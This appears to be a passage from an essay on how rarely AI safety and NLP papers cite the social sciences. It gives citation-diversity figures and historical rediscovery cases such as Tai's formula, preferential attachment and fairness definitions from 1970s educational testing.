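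These accounts make simple arrogance a less likely explanation, but they probably come from unusually open-minded people. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through the same conference where Roytburg and Miller presented their work, and 77 of their 93 participants said they belonged to more than one research area. The obstacles also matter less for citation than for fieldwork, because reading Mancur Olson costs much less than interviewing a hundred users.

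### The count nobody has made

No published study seems to have measured how often AI safety papers cite sociology, economics or political science. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's list of open questions includes what mix of disciplines is behind each field and what effects that mix has. The October 2024 forum thread only collected suspected cases.

In *The Incomplete Bridge*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined 1,006 papers on language models and the 2,544 psychology publications they cite. Researchers could use the same methods to study which social science publications safety papers cite, although forum posts would be harder to study because they have no reference lists.

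A total would also count a passing mention the same as a borrowed theory. *How Do We Engage with Other Disciplines?* (2026) offers a way to score how deeply a paper uses each work it cites. In one of its examples, a paper on language models adopts a set of categories from cognitive science with little explanation of why they suit its purpose. The study finds that authors tend to take ideas and claims from other disciplines but methods from their own. If safety researchers do this too, they may cite the idea of a normal accident but ignore how sociologists investigate one.

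### Is AI safety unusual?

Even a reliable count would need a baseline, and the best one is natural language processing, the branch of AI that produced today's language models. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023), in *We are Who We Cite*, traced about 3.1 million citations from 77,000 papers in that field. They found that 81.8% went to computer science, 7.6% to linguistics, 2.6% to psychology and 1.0% to sociology.

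They summarize the spread of a field's citations in a single number,

D = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …),

where each *p* is the share of citations that goes to one discipline. *D* is the chance that two citations picked at random go to different disciplines. A field that cited only itself would score 0, and one that divided its citations equally among four disciplines would score 0.75. If 80% went to computer science and 20% to sociology, the score would be 1 − (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.32. Natural language processing fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022, its lowest score ever, while most other fields did not become narrower.

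AI as a whole has a similar history. *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found that early AI researchers often cited philosophy, geography and art, whereas recent ones mostly cite mathematics and computer science. According to *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026), researchers in language processing, machine learning and computer vision also favour their own branch of AI, citing it 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as they would if they chose papers without regard to branch.

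If technical safety papers gave 1% of their citations to sociology, they would be typical of related research. That would be a fair defence of a paper on the inner workings of a language model, but a weak one for a paper about markets, governments or arms races, because its readers would expect it to cite people who study those subjects.

### A formula for blood sugar

Rediscovery also happens well outside AI. In 1994 the journal *Diabetes Care* published a paper by Mary Tai on how to find the total area under a curve, such as a patient's blood sugar over time. Tai divided the area into rectangles and triangles. If blood sugar rises from 90 to 150 in 60 minutes, the rectangle has an area of 90 × 60 = 5,400 and the triangle on top of it has an area of ½ × 60 × 60 = 1,800, which makes 7,200. The trapezoid rule, which students learn in introductory calculus, multiplies the average height by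 the width:

(90 + 150) / 2 × 60 = 7,200.

The two methods are the same. Babylonian astronomers used the idea more than two thousand years ago to calculate how far Jupiter had moved.

The journal printed letters from readers later that year, including one titled "Tai's Formula Is the Trapezoidal Rule". Tai replied that she had worked out the method independently years earlier, and had published it because colleagues who used it wanted something to cite. The correction was quick and complete because anyone could check that the formulas matched. But the paper remains in the literature, and other researchers have cited it hundreds of times.

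### Physicists and social networks

In 1999 the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert explained why a few web pages have an enormous number of links. In their model, a new page is more likely to link to pages that already have many links. They called this "preferential attachment". Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, had published almost the same model in 1976 to explain why a few scientific papers receive so many citations. Price called the process "cumulative advantage" and connected it with Merton's work on unequal credit, but the theory became much better known under Barabási and Albert's names.

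This correction took several years and came from both sides. Mark Newman, also a physicist, described Price's earlier work in a widely read review in 2003. In 2004, the sociologist Phillip Bonacich reviewed two popular books on the new network science under the title "The Invasion of the Physicists". One was by Duncan Watts, who had trained in applied mechanics. His well-known 1998 paper with Steven Strogatz on "small worlds", networks in which a short chain of acquaintances connects almost any two people, had cited Stanley Milgram's 1960s experiments on the subject. Watts later became a professor of sociology and wrote a review for sociologists that connected the old research with the new.

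The newcomers did add something, because they had the computers and data to test their models on the web, power grids and living cells at a scale that earlier students of social networks could not.

### Fifty years of fair tests

The closest parallel to AI safety comes from research on fairness in machine learning. In 2016 Moritz Hardt and two co-authors proposed a standard called "equality of opportunity". In university admissions, it requires that applicants who would succeed have the same chance of getting in, whichever group they belong to. Nancy Cole had proposed this standard for educational tests in 1973. In the same year, Robert Linn described a different standard, which requires that admitted applicants be equally likely to succeed in each group.

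Suppose a university uses one test for two groups of 100 applicants. In each group, it admits 80% of those who would succeed and 20% of those who would fail.

| | Would succeed | Would fail | Admitted and succeed | Admitted and fail | Success rate of those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 | 40 | 48 | 8 | 86% |
| Group B | 30 | 70 | 24 | 14 | 63% |

The test meets Cole's standard because, in each group, 80% of the applicants who would succeed get in. It fails Linn's because 86% of those admitted from group A succeed, but only 63% of those admitted from group B do. In 2016 and 2017, machine-learning researchers proved that several standards of this kind can't all hold at once unless the groups have the same success rate or the predictions are perfect. Richard Darlington had shown in 1971 that the main definitions of a fair test usually contradict one another.

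Ben Hutchinson and Margaret Mitchell, then at Google, described these and other matches in "50 Years of Test (Un)fairness" (2019). They found that some of the older definitions were identical to the new ones, and that the older work contained insights machine-learning researchers had largely overlooked. Testing researchers had argued for years over the correct mathematical definition of fairness without agreeing on one, and their interest in the debate had faded by the end of the 1970s. Many turned to the more practical task of finding individual test questions that were unexpectedly hard for one group and removing or rewriting them. Machine-learning researchers who knew this history would have had good reason to doubt that another formula could settle the matter.

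Hutchinson and Mitchell presented their paper at the main conference on fairness in machine learning, where the researchers who needed it would see it. The textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, which Hardt co-wrote, now credits the research on testing in its notes. AI safety researchers have published a few corrections of this kind to their own field, such as Carlier and Davidson's review of principal–agent theory.
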